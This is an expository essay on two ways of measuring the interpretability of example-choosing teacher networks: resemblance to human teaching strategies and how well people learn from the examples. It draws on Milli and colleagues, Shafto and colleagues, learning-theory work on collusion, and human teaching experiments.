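# Two definitions of interpretability: resembling human strategies and teaching humans

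## Where the two definitions come from

Roughly speaking, a machine learning model is interpretable when people can make sense of what it does. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. This matters when someone claims that one model is more interpretable than another, because testing that claim requires a measurement, and two reasonable measurements may rank the models differently. Two such measurements come from work on neural networks that teach by example.

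The setting is a game in which a teacher tries to convey a concept, such as "dog", "red" or a particular rectangle, to a student. The teacher cannot name the concept and can only show examples, which are single items of evidence such as a photograph or a point. The student guesses the concept after each example. Either party may be a person or a network. Suppose the teacher is a network and picks photographs from which its student reliably guesses "dog". What would make those picks interpretable?

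Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, begin with what a human teacher would do. A person who teaches "dog" does not show only dalmatians, because dalmatians fit the concept "dalmatian" just as well as they fit "dog". A dalmatian and a poodle together rule the narrower concept out. (They also fit "animal", but a student who looks for the narrowest category that covers both will stop at "dog".)

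The set of possible concepts is $\mathcal{C}$, and the set of possible examples is $\mathcal{E}$. The teacher is a function $T: \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{E}$ that takes the true concept and the student's latest guess and returns the next example, so it can react to a mistake. The student is a function $S: \mathcal{E} \to \mathcal{C}$ with a memory of earlier examples, and it returns a guess. A loss function $\mathcal{L}(c, \hat{c})$ measures how wrong the guess $\hat{c}$ is when the true concept is $c$, and training reduces this loss. The loss does not refer to people, so two networks that train together can do well on it with examples that mean nothing to a human observer. A low loss therefore does not show whether the teacher's choices are interpretable.

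### Two measures and their authors

Milli and colleagues therefore measured interpretability in two separate ways. Strategy similarity is how closely the teacher's choices match a strategy that people would design for the same task. A network teaching "dog" would score high on this measure if it showed a mix of breeds, as a person would. Teaching effectiveness is how much better people learn from the teacher's examples than from a comparison set, in this case random examples of the concept. The network would score high here if people who saw its photographs picked up the right concept more often. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018), a shorter account of the same work, gives a practical reason to care about both measures. It presents the work as a step towards a common language for people and computers that work together.

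The pair of measures comes from Milli and colleagues. They cite three works for the statement that interpretability has no universally agreed definition: Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Weller's *Challenges for Transparency* (2017) and Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). None of the three proposes this pair. Instead of picking one definition from the literature, Milli and colleagues used two measures together, hoping to capture the notion more robustly, and they never present the two as rivals.

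### The missing definition

Lipton noticed that papers regularly called their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. After surveying the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined, not that researchers shared a definition nobody had written down. Some researchers mean that a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time. Others mean that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that the training algorithm comes with guarantees. Others want only a useful explanation after the fact, even if it doesn't show how the model works. A model can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a linear model with a huge number of inputs has a well-understood training algorithm, but nobody could work through its calculations by hand. Lipton recommended that anyone claiming interpretability first fix a specific definition, and Milli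 and colleagues fixed two.

Weller writes about "transparency", which he finds just as ambiguous, partly because people want it for different purposes. He lists eight types and goals. A developer wants to find bugs, a rejected loan applicant wants to challenge the decision, and a company may want its customers to feel comfortable and keep using the product. Each goal may need a different explanation and a different measure of success. An explanation with no content can achieve the last goal, and it could score well on a measure of how satisfied people are. Weller recalls an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. When they gave no reason, 60% of their requests succeeded. When they gave the empty reason that they had to make copies, 93% did, compared with 94% when they gave a real reason.

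*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field still has no agreed definition of interpretability and proposes one. For example, a function might take two features of a picture and return whether the digit in it is even, in a toy world that contains only zeros and ones. A person can let the function run and translate its answer into words, or she can translate the features into words ("not a one, not red") and work out the answer herself. If both routes lead to the same answer for every input, the function is interpretable to her; if they agree only for some inputs, it is partly interpretable. Checking every input is impractical, since a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels has about $10^{30}$ versions, so much of the paper deals with assumptions that shrink the task. The definition compares only the answers, not whether the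 person could learn a concept from the function.

Others doubt that a general definition is possible. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) cites and opposes Murphy's view that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist. Some definitions would also exclude Milli and colleagues' measures. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability in terms of a model's structural and mechanistic inner workings. Milli and colleagues measure only which examples the teacher produces (strategy similarity) and what people do with them (teaching effectiveness), so a teacher network could score perfectly on both and still not be interpretable under the physics definition.

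### Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as a system's "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms" to a person. They based this on a dictionary entry for "interpret", and they concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their definition specifies a human audience but includes no test for whether a system meets it. Most of their paper is about why anyone needs interpretability and how to find out whether a system has it.

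Many systems, such as postal sorting machines, are used without explaining their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a system may not need to explain itself either because its mistakes do little harm or because we trust it after long use. They argue that explanation is needed when the formal problem is incomplete, meaning that people care about something the objective leaves out and cannot fully write it down. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position and reason with it, but they cannot do this for failures missing from their list of possible failures. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of incompleteness include safety, where no one can test a complex system end to end, and ethics, where a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. In another example, a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without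 accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. An explanation can make the effects of such gaps visible, though it does not close them.

Lipton had reached nearly the same conclusion a year earlier, and he retells a case that shows how serious the gap can be. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, the asthma patients would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

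The teaching game has a similar gap, though Milli and colleagues do not argue in these terms. The loss fully accounts for the student network's errors but not for whether a person could follow the lesson. Each of the two measures is an attempt to assess that.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by how much they involve people and how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. To evaluate software that gives homework hints, for instance, researchers check whether students do better on a test afterwards. Human-grounded evaluation also uses human subjects but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. An experimenter might use an abstract puzzle to find out which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human subjects. It relies on a proxy for human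 understanding, such as a model's sparsity (how few features it uses), and Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to have already validated the proxy on people.

For human-grounded evaluation they list three possible tasks:

- Forced choice: people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- Forward simulation: people see an explanation and an input, and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
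- Counterfactual simulation: people see an explanation, an input and an output, and must work out what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

The list goes from measuring opinion to measuring performance. Forced choice records which explanation people think is better, and the copying-machine result is a reason to be cautious about such judgments. In the two simulation tasks, an experimenter can mark people's answers right or wrong.

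### Where the two measures fit

Milli and colleagues do not place their measures in this scheme, so any placement is inferred from how the measures work. Strategy similarity resembles a functionally-grounded proxy because it needs no human subjects. Once the researchers have written down the human-designed strategy, a computer can score the teacher against it. The fit is loose, since a proxy such as sparsity is a property of the model itself, whereas strategy similarity compares the teacher with a human way of teaching. Human judgement enters the measure at the design stage, when someone decides what the intuitive strategy is.

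Teaching effectiveness is human-grounded because the subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the concepts were artificial. The same kind of test would have been application-grounded, like the one for homework hints, if it had used real pupils and material they needed to learn. The teaching test doesn't quite match any of the three tasks on the list. In forward simulation, a person succeeds by predicting the model's output, including its errors, whereas in the teaching test they succeed by getting the concept right, regardless of what any network would have answered.

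Weller comes closer to the teaching definition. He suggests judging an explanation that one agent gives another by how much the receiver's performance improves, and he thinks the same might work for people. If a beginner at chess plays better after hearing that she should try to control the centre, the advice was a good explanation, and nobody had to measure her understanding directly. Some methods explain an image classifier's answer by marking the part of the picture that led to it. Weller considers it unhelpful to compare the marked part with what a human finds relevant, a test related to strategy similarity. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a good explanation has to show the snow.

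Weller's work, one of those cited on the missing definition, contains a sketch of teaching effectiveness and an objection that seems to pose a problem for strategy similarity. That doesn't make it the source of either measure, since Milli and colleagues cite it only on the definition. The objection also doesn't apply directly to strategy similarity, because a marked region is supposed to show how a classifier works, whereas the teacher's photographs are supposed to convey "dog".

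Few papers on interpretability test their methods on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted 128 papers with such a test, 0.70% of those it surveyed, and many of these did little more than ask people whether they found the method explainable. The survey in *Position* (2026) found user studies in 11% of papers, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's output. It left out venues for human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The two surveys apparently counted different things, but on either count most researchers never find out whether a measure without human subjects agrees with one that has them. Milli and colleagues used both kinds of measure on the same teacher networks, so the two can be compared.

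The choice between the two measures matters only when they disagree. A network might pick photographs of dogs that no human teacher would think of, and people might learn "dog" faster from them than from the usual mix of breeds. Or it might copy the human strategy exactly and still leave people with the wrong idea, because they expected a different sort of concept. Milli and colleagues gave no rule for a teacher that is interpretable by only one measure. They hardly needed one for their own purpose, since the teacher they recommend beat random examples on both.

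## How examples can teach a network and mean nothing to a person

Whether a teacher network's examples make sense to people depends largely on how the networks are trained. Milli and colleagues compared two procedures. In joint training, the teacher and the student learn at the same time and adapt to each other. In best-response training, the student first learns from random examples, and the teacher then has to teach that student as it is.

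### Joint training

Joint training was the standard procedure for networks that learn to communicate. One pass goes like this:

1. The computer draws a batch of concepts and sets the student's guess for each one to zero.
2. The teacher receives the true concept and the student's latest guess, and outputs an example.
3. The student receives the example and outputs a new guess. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the student has seen a set number of examples.
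4. The computer adjusts both networks slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

The passes continue until the loss stops falling. Suppose that early in training the teacher happens to show a giraffe for "dog", and the student guesses wrong. The teacher could reduce the loss by switching to pictures of dogs, or the student could reduce it by learning that a giraffe means "dog". Both networks are free to change, and the loss is equally low either way. If the student learns the giraffe's meaning, the two networks have a private code, a mapping from examples to concepts that works only for parties who share it. Milli and colleagues use this example, along with a hippo that stands for "siamese cat".

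There are many such codes. Suppose a teacher and a student $S$ succeed with sensible examples, and let $\pi$ be any rule that swaps the examples around one for one. A new teacher applies $\pi$ to every example before showing it, and a new student undoes the swap before guessing. Since $S(\pi^{-1}(\pi(e))) = S(e)$, the new pair makes the same guesses and has the same loss. With only ten pictures there are $10!$, or about 3.6 million, such rules, and nearly all of them would baffle an onlooker. Joint training could still produce the sensible pair, but the loss doesn't favor it over the others.

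In the rectangle version of the game, the teacher may show two points. Their four coordinates are enough to describe a rectangle by the positions of its left, right, bottom and top edges. The teacher can therefore send the whole description, and it can encode it in endless ways. It could show two opposite corners, or shift those corners three units to the right, which might put them outside the rectangle. When Milli and colleagues trained the networks jointly, the student did find the rectangle after two points, but it was unclear how the points related to the rectangle or what rule the student was following. OpenAI describes the two dots as looking random to a human while still encoding the rectangle's dimensions.

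Other researchers had tried to make the codes that networks use to communicate more readable by restricting the vocabulary or the speaker's capacity to memorise. These restrictions are hard to apply to examples, because a point always has two coordinates and a teacher that picks photographs from a fixed set has no vocabulary to restrict.

### Best-response training

Best-response training uses the same networks and the same loss, but never updates both networks together. In the first stage there is no teacher. The student sees random true examples of each concept, such as photographs of dogs for "dog", and learns to guess the concept from them. The researchers then freeze the student. In the second stage the game runs as before, except that only the teacher changes. (The name comes from game theory, where a best response is the best strategy against what the other party already does.)

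If the teacher now shows a giraffe for "dog", the student guesses wrong and cannot learn to guess correctly. The teacher can reduce the loss only by finding pictures that this student already takes for dogs.

In the first stage of the rectangle task, the student sees ten random points from inside each rectangle, so it learns to guess rectangles that contain every point it has seen. If the teacher then places a point outside the true rectangle, the student stretches its guess to include that point and gets the rectangle wrong. The teacher therefore learns to stay inside the rectangle, although no rule requires it to. With only two points to give, it does best to place them near opposite corners, because these show how far the rectangle extends in every direction.

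This is a reason to expect sensible examples, though it doesn't prove they will be sensible. The student has learned to interpret ordinary examples, but it could respond in any way to a very strange one. A teacher that can output any numbers might therefore find a strange input that happens to produce the right guess. This is less likely when the teacher has to choose from a fixed set of real photographs.

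Milli and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two procedures may also help explain why people teach so differently from networks. Human teachers and pupils cannot optimise jointly. A schoolteacher can't change a pupil's brain so that a picture of a giraffe comes to mean "dog", so she has to work with the way the pupil already learns.

### A model of a helpful teacher

The idea for the two stages came from cognitive science. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher and a student who each take the other's reasoning into account. In the notation used here, with $c$ for a concept and $e$ for an example, their model is

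$$P_{\text{teacher}}(e \mid c) \propto P_{\text{student}}(c \mid e)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{student}}(c \mid e) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(e \mid c)\,P(c)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the values on the right must be scaled to make the probabilities add up to one. In the first rule, the teacher favours examples that make the student more confident in the true concept, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and at a very large $\alpha$ it shows only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$ throughout, so the teacher is twice as likely to pick an example that makes the student twice as confident. They prefer a soft rule like this because a real teacher may be mistaken about how the student thinks. The second rule is Bayes' theorem. The student weighs each concept by how plausible it was beforehand,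 $P(c)$, and by how likely a teacher of that concept would be to show this example.

Each rule needs the output of the other, so the calculation has to start somewhere. It starts from a teacher who picks at random among the true examples. Suppose that there are only two concepts, "dalmatian" and "dog", each with prior probability 1/2, and two photographs, one of a dalmatian and one of a poodle. "Dalmatian" allows only the dalmatian photo. "Dog" allows both, so the random teacher of "dog" shows each half of the time. For a student who sees the dalmatian photo,

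$$P_{\text{student}}(\text{dog} \mid \text{dalmatian photo}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + 1 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac13$$

After the poodle photo, the probability of "dog" is 1, since no other concept allows that photo. The teacher of "dog" now chooses between the photos in the ratio 1/3 to 1, so it shows the dalmatian with probability 1/4 and the poodle with probability 3/4, up from 1/2.

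A second round raises the poodle's probability to 5/6, a third to 7/8, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. In the limit, a dalmatian photo means "dalmatian", because anyone who wanted to teach "dog" would have shown the poodle. Shafto and colleagues take their predictions from the stable result of these rounds, but they do not claim that people run through them in their heads.

The two rules have other stable solutions, and some of these are private codes. Suppose the teacher always shows the dalmatian for "dog" and the poodle for "dalmatian", and the student expects this. The student is then always right, both rules hold, and neither has a reason to change. The random start excludes this solution because the poodle photo begins with probability zero under "dalmatian", and the rules only multiply, take powers and rescale, so that probability stays at zero.

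Milli and colleagues compare best-response training to one round of this model. Training the student on random examples corresponds to applying the student's rule once, and training the teacher against that student corresponds to applying the teacher's rule once. The analogy is loose because the teacher network is trained to minimise a loss, so it behaves more like a teacher with a large $\alpha$, who would show the poodle nearly every time after a single round.

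They also tried two variations, which they report in a footnote without figures. Using more than one best response did not make the lessons more interpretable. Joint training of a student that had already learned from random examples produced codes no more interpretable than those from joint training alone. Starting with a sensible student is evidently not enough if the student can still change. The equations would not have predicted this, because in them an example that starts at zero stays at zero. The networks have no such constraint, so once both can change again, the student can learn to accept an example that its first lessons would have excluded. This is probably what happened, though they do not give a cause.

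### The rectangle game with people

Shafto and colleagues also tested their model on people. In one experiment, 18 students at the University of Louisville acted as teachers. They saw rectangles on a board and clicked on points to help someone else work out where each rectangle was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. The analysis focused on trials with two points and adjusted for the size of each region, since a large region would attract more clicks by chance. After this adjustment, 87% of the points inside the rectangle were in the corners. Of the points outside, 97% were in the band nearest the rectangle. This agrees with the model, because a point just inside a corner or just outside an edge excludes the most alternatives.

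The same 18 people and 26 others then played the learner. The experimenters generated points from preset patterns, presented them as a teacher's choices, and had people draw the rectangle they thought the teacher had in mind. When both points were inside the rectangle, people tended to draw it tightly, with the points near its corners. Because no teacher had chosen the points, the experiment could show how people interpreted them but not how often they would recover a real teacher's rectangle.

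Another 29 people chose two points themselves and then found out whether each was inside. The points showed no significant tendency to fall in the corners of their rectangles. This makes sense, because a point picked blindly is unlikely to mark a corner.

In another experiment in the 2014 paper, people drew different conclusions from examples depending on whether they were told that a teacher had picked them. The concept was a typical range of line lengths, and 84 people saw three lines and rated whether other lines belonged to the same category. Some saw lines that a teacher had picked and others saw random ones, and the experimenters varied separately what they told people about the source. People who believed that the lines were random accepted a wider range of lengths than people who believed that a teacher had picked them, although a wider range isn't necessarily a worse answer. *Pedagogical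 learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) summarises the rectangle study as showing that learners did worse when they were told that helpful points were random, but the 2014 paper has no such condition for rectangles, since the comparison group chose its own points.

*Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, gives an example of how people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Bob presses two buttons on a box at once, and a light comes on. Either button alone might be responsible, or the light might need both. If Bob is deliberately showing you how the box works, you can conclude that the light needs both, because otherwise he would have pressed only the one that mattered.

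The student in best-response training learned from random examples, so it does not expect a helpful teacher. Ouyang and Frank built a learner that does. They asked people to teach rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits", and gave the examples to two models that chose among three candidate rules. One model treated the examples as random, and the other assumed that a helpful teacher had picked them. The second generally did as well or better, and in one case it raised the probability of the correct rule from 0.25 to 0.8. Another round of reasoning can therefore help a student learn, even though it did not make the lessons of Milli and colleagues' networks more interpretable.

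### Coding tricks in learning theory

Learning theorists had found private codes long before this in mathematical models of teaching, and they call them coding tricks or collusion. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard case. The teacher and the student agree on a numbered list of concepts and a numbered list of examples, and the teacher shows the seventh example to convey the seventh concept. This is extremely efficient, but the content of the examples is irrelevant. It would fail with a human teacher who didn't have the machine's lists.

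*Teaching a Smarter Learner* (Goldman and Mathias, 1993) gives the best-known condition against such tricks. Earlier models required the teacher to succeed with any student whose guesses fitted the examples. Goldman and Mathias instead let a particular teacher and student work as a pair, but every example must be correctly labelled as belonging to the concept or not. The student must also still reach the right answer if someone adds more correctly labelled examples to the teacher's.

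This condition rules out, for example, the pair agreeing that "a giraffe is not one" stands for "dog" and "a hippo is not one" stands for "siamese cat". Both statements are true of both concepts, so they meet the requirement of truth. But if the concept is "dog" and a student receives both statements, the one about the hippo only adds true information, so the student must still answer "dog". By the same reasoning, it must also answer "siamese cat", and it cannot give both answers. In Milli and colleagues' game, every example counts as an instance of the concept, so using a giraffe to teach "dog" would already fail the requirement of truth.

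Zilles and colleagues consider this condition too strict for a student who knows that the teacher is helpful. Such a student can learn from which examples the teacher chose, and extra examples from a third party may spoil that inference. For example, there might be three items and four possible concepts: all three items, items 2 and 3, item 3 alone, or nothing. In their method, a teacher may convey "items 2 and 3" by saying only that item 1 is not in the concept, and "item 3 alone" by saying only that item 3 is in it. Both statements are true of both concepts, so if the student received them together, Goldman and Mathias's condition would again require two different answers. The method therefore breaks the condition even though it uses no numbered list.

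Zilles and colleagues propose instead that the lesson must stay the same if the examples or concepts are listed in a different order, or if "in" and "out" trade places for some item across all the concepts. This rules out the numbered lists, since renumbering would change the code, but it still permits very short lessons. Suppose the items are strings of four binary digits, and the teacher gives 0100 and 0111 as members. Most people would guess the concept is "starts with 01", because a helpful teacher would have varied the first two digits if they hadn't mattered. Zilles and colleagues prove that two examples are enough for any concept of this type, for strings of any length. Without the assumption of a helpful teacher, the hardest such concept for strings of $m$ digits takes $2^m$ examples.

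Neither condition refers to people, so a lesson can satisfy one of them without resembling anything a person would do. A lesson can also resemble what people do and still break a condition. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people generally preferred to teach with examples that belonged to the concept. A teacher who picks members simply because they are members would choose different examples if "in" and "out" were swapped. This breaks Zilles and colleagues' condition, though most of us would not call it cheating.

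As Milli and colleagues describe it, Angluin and Krikis (1997), in *Teachers, Learners and Black Boxes*, instead gave the teacher and the student incompatible sets of hypotheses. The two then can't use a code that depends on both describing concepts in the same way. Theorists have still not settled on one definition. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching based Parameters*, note that many models use Goldman and Mathias's condition, but that some recent papers describe it as unnatural in certain applications and use alternatives.

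The theorists define collusion and then look for pairs that provably avoid it. Milli and colleagues adopt none of these conditions. Instead, they change the training procedure and measure whether the lessons become more interpretable. Their procedure also lets the teacher try out examples on the student, which it would need to do under almost any definition. In *Teaching a black-box learner* (2019), Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues prove that if a teacher doesn't know how a student represents concepts and can't interact with it, the teacher can do no better than give random examples. With interaction, it can find a good set efficiently. In best-response training, the teacher interacts only with a network. If a person then takes the student's place, the lesson can help her only to the extent that she interprets examples as the network did.

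## Interpretability as similarity to a human-designed strategy

To measure strategy similarity, Milli and colleagues decided how a sensible person would teach in each task, then computed how closely the teacher network's examples matched this reference strategy. They also scored random examples and those of a jointly trained teacher, because a distance is hard to interpret without knowing what distance chance would give.

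In each of the four tasks, the teacher could show two examples. For rectangles and line lengths, the score is a distance from the reference. For pictures, which the teacher picks from a fixed set, the score is the percentage of lessons that follow the reference exactly.

### Distances from corners and peaks

For rectangles, the reference strategy is to show two opposite corners. A rectangle has two diagonals, and either end of a diagonal can come first, so there are four acceptable lessons. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the teacher's points and $S(c)$ is the set of acceptable pairs, the distance is

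$$d(e,c) = \min_{(s_1,s_2)\in S(c)} \left( \lVert e_1 - s_1\rVert_2 + \lVert e_2 - s_2\rVert_2 \right)$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Suppose the rectangle has corners at (0,0) and (6,4), and the teacher shows (1,1) and then (5,4). The first point is $\sqrt2$ away from (0,0) and the second is 1 away from (6,4), so the sum is $\sqrt2 + 1 \approx 2.41$. Matching the points to the other diagonal gives at least $\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{17} \approx 7.29$, and reversing the order on the first diagonal gives about 12.23. The score is the smallest of these sums, so this lesson scores 2.41, compared with 0 for a perfect lesson.

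Across many rectangles, the best-response teacher's points were on average much closer to opposite corners than random points or the jointly trained teacher's points were. Milli and colleagues plot these averages but do not give the numbers in the text.

The distance is not scaled to the size of the rectangle, so the same score can come from a good lesson or a poor one. A teacher that puts both points at the centre of a 2-by-2 square reveals nothing about the square's size but scores 2.83, not much worse than the lesson above. In a 20-by-20 square, the same mistake would score 28.28, and a score of 2.41 would mean both points were almost exactly in the corners. Large rectangles therefore have more influence on the average. Dividing each distance by the rectangle's diagonal would fix this, since two points at the centre would then always score 1. The lack of scaling probably doesn't change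 the ranking of the three kinds of lesson, because the gap was large, but it makes the averages hard to interpret on their own.

The second task uses lines of different lengths. Each concept has two typical lengths, or peaks, between 0 and 20, just as "lamp" covers both desk lamps and floor lamps. Random examples come from two bell curves of equal weight, one around each peak, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reference strategy is to show one line at each peak. The score is the distance $\lVert e - c\rVert_2$ between the pair of examples and the pair of peaks, after sorting both from short to long.

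Suppose the peaks are at 8 and 16, and the teacher shows a line of length 15 and then one of length 8. After sorting by length, one line matches its peak and the other is off by 1, so the distance is 1. Without sorting, it would be about 10.6 because the longer line came first. Two lines of length 8 would have a distance of 8. Random examples are often far from the reference because half the time both come from around the same peak. The best-response teacher again came closer to the reference than random examples or the jointly trained teacher, whose choices Milli and colleagues could not interpret.

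In both tasks, the reference lesson consists of the numbers that define the concept, so a teacher scores well if it sends those numbers directly. The jointly trained teacher learned a different code.

### Shared properties and common ancestors

In the third task, the teacher shows small images that vary in size (three values), colour (three), shape (two) and border (two). One to three of these properties define a concept. The reference strategy is to show two images that have only the required properties in common. To teach "red", the best-response teacher showed a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one. Since the two images share only their colour, nothing else can be part of the concept. The images in a random pair might both have borders, and then the student could not tell "red" from "red with a border".

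Milli and colleagues found that 87% of the best-response teacher's lessons met this standard, compared with 36% of random lessons and none of the jointly trained teacher's.

The reported 36% can be worked out from the design. Two random red images differ in size with probability 2/3, in shape with probability 1/2 and in border with probability 1/2, so they share only their colour 1/6 of the time. Averaged over all possible concepts, the chance of a match is about 19% when the concept requires one property, 33% when it requires two and 57% when it requires three. If these three kinds of concept are equally common, the overall average is 36%. The task is therefore much harder for "red" than for "small red circle", where only the border has to differ. Milli and colleagues don't break down the 87% by kind of concept, so it is unclear how well the teacher did on the hard ones.

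The jointly trained teacher's 0% is well below chance. Random examples always belong to the concept, whereas in a private code, a blue square can stand for "red". The score is also all-or-nothing. Two red images that happen to share a border fail just as two images with no red in them do, so the 0% doesn't measure how far the teacher was from the reference.

The fourth task uses photographs from ImageNet, a database that sorts pictures into a tree of categories. Milli and colleagues took three parts of the tree: apes (16 concepts), parrots (19) and felines (57). The teacher could show only photographs from the narrowest categories, such as "orangutan", but it also had to teach broader ones. The reference strategy is to pick two photographs whose lowest common ancestor, the narrowest category that contains both, is the concept. To teach "ape", for example, the teacher could show an orangutan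 and a siamang, but not a gibbon and a siamang, because those two share the narrower category "lesser ape".

The best-response teacher followed this strategy 100% of the time when it taught the broader categories. The jointly trained teacher followed it no more than 20% of the time in each of the three trees, and did worse than random examples.

Every photograph of an orangutan counts the same, whether it is typical or strange. The score also assumes that the learner categorizes animals as ImageNet does. Someone who has never heard of lesser apes might look at a gibbon and a siamang and conclude that the concept is "ape", or even "monkey", but the lesson would still get the maximum score.

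### What the score leaves out

Strategy similarity measures which examples the teacher chooses, not how it chooses them. Replacing the network with a table that listed the same two corners for each rectangle would not change the score. The order of the examples doesn't affect the score either, and a lesson that responds to the student's mistakes scores no higher than one fixed in advance.

A teacher can also score badly by following a simple rule that differs from the reference. Suppose it always shows the centre of the rectangle and then the top right corner. These two points determine the rectangle, and the rule takes only a few seconds to learn. For the rectangle in the example above, the teacher would show (3,2) and (6,4) and score about 3.61, which is worse than the two carelessly chosen corners. I think the worse score is fair if the goal is to make lessons that people understand without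 instruction, since most people would take these points for the corners of a smaller rectangle. It would be less fair if people could be told the rule first.

### Where the reference strategies come from

Milli and colleagues call all four reference strategies intuitive, but they cite data on how people teach for only one of them, the corners, and the data support it a little loosely. In the rectangle game with people, Shafto and colleagues divided each rectangle into a three-by-three grid and counted the points that fell in the four corner cells. Two points in the same corner would have counted too, and they did not report how often a teacher's two points fell in opposite corners.

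The closest evidence for line lengths comes from another experiment in the same paper. Shafto and colleagues gave 27 cards with lines on them to 28 Berkeley students. Most of the lines were close to a single typical length. The students chose three cards to teach someone else which lengths were common. Nearly half picked one short line, one medium and one long, to show the range as well as the typical length. The experiment didn't test two peaks with only two examples, where people might show either the peaks or the shortest and longest lines.

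For the tree of categories, Milli and colleagues cite Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum's finding that people take such trees into account when they generalise from an example. This makes the reference strategy plausible, since a teacher who knows how people generalise would choose examples from different branches. But the finding is about how people learn, so it doesn't show that they teach this way.

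The paper cites no study of human teachers for the images with shared properties, although one existed. That study suggests that people rarely teach as well as a computed strategy would.

### How people teach when nobody tells them how

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) asked 160 Mechanical Turk workers to teach a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. Each face had 8 or 16 features, each with two possible values, and between two and eight of the features defined the type. An angry face, for example, had raised outer brows and a downturned mouth. The workers knew which features mattered. They could show the robot as many faces as they liked, angry or not, and test it at any time.

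The robot kept track of every concept that fitted the examples so far, and gave an answer only when all of these concepts agreed. Otherwise it replied that it was not sure. For such a learner, there is a known way to teach with as few examples as possible:

1. Show one angry face.
2. Change every feature that doesn't matter, and show the result, which is still an angry face.
3. Change one feature that does matter, and show the result as a face that is not angry. Change it back, and repeat this for each of the other features that matter.

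The first two steps produce a pair of examples that share only the required features, which is exactly Milli and colleagues' reference strategy. (Their teacher has no way to label an image as falling outside the concept, so there is no third step.)

Half of the workers received these instructions. The others were told only that they should teach well with few examples and that the best teacher would earn a bonus. Of the 80 workers without the instructions, 17 eventually gave the robot enough information to identify the concept, and one did so with the fewest possible examples. Of the 80 with the instructions, 41 succeeded, 17 of them with the fewest possible examples. After as many examples as an optimal teacher would need, the robot classified 39% of faces correctly when its teacher lacked the instructions and 82% when its teacher had them.

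These figures understate how well the workers taught, because the robot's answer was counted as wrong whenever it was unsure. A learner that guessed might have done well with the same examples. The figures also cover the whole lesson, including the faces that were not angry, so we can't tell from them how many people began with two faces that shared only the required features. But Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that people often changed one feature at a time. Someone who does this starts with two nearly identical faces, and so would fail Milli and colleagues' test.

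It may still be a sensible way to teach a person. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the workers treated the robot like a human pupil, who would struggle to keep track of many changes at once. They stress that the workers were poor teachers only for this robot and might have been optimal for another learner.

Advice also helped in three smaller experiments with 40 people each. In one, people taught the same kinds of faces with looser advice, which was to vary the angry faces as much as possible and make the others almost angry. This helped, though less than the step-by-step instructions. In another, people taught a program to tell polar bears from other animals by colour. Without advice they tended to show typical polar bears, while with it they showed more varied ones, along with other animals in the snow. The advice made the program more accurate after five examples, but the difference had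 disappeared by the end of the lesson. In the last, people drew the Greek letter alpha with a mouse, and similar advice improved the program's final accuracy.

People also change how they teach as they gain experience. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021) had 800 people teach a program to locate the borders on a coloured map. Each person had eight clicks per map and saw the program's guesses and score after every click, but received no explanation of how it learned. Some people taught a nearest-neighbour program, which gives each spot the colour of the closest click. Those who could see their earlier clicks did no better than random clicking on the first map, but beat it on every later one. People who taught a program based on if-then rules beat random clicking from the start and did not clearly improve after that. For the nearest-neighbour program, a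 reference strategy based on the first map would therefore differ from one based on the last, even though the whole session took only about ten minutes.

### Should the reference be what people do?

The face experiment shows a problem with using what people actually do as the reference for strategy similarity. A network that imitated the average worker who received no instructions would get an excellent score, even though its lessons would usually leave the robot unsure of the concept. It would even score higher than a network that taught the robot perfectly.

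The alternative is to use a strategy that people would endorse once they saw it, even if they would not have thought of it. This is closer to what Milli and colleagues seem to mean by intuitive, human-designed strategies. Most people who see the large red square and the small red circle will probably agree that this is a good way to teach "red". However, the people who endorsed these strategies were the researchers themselves.

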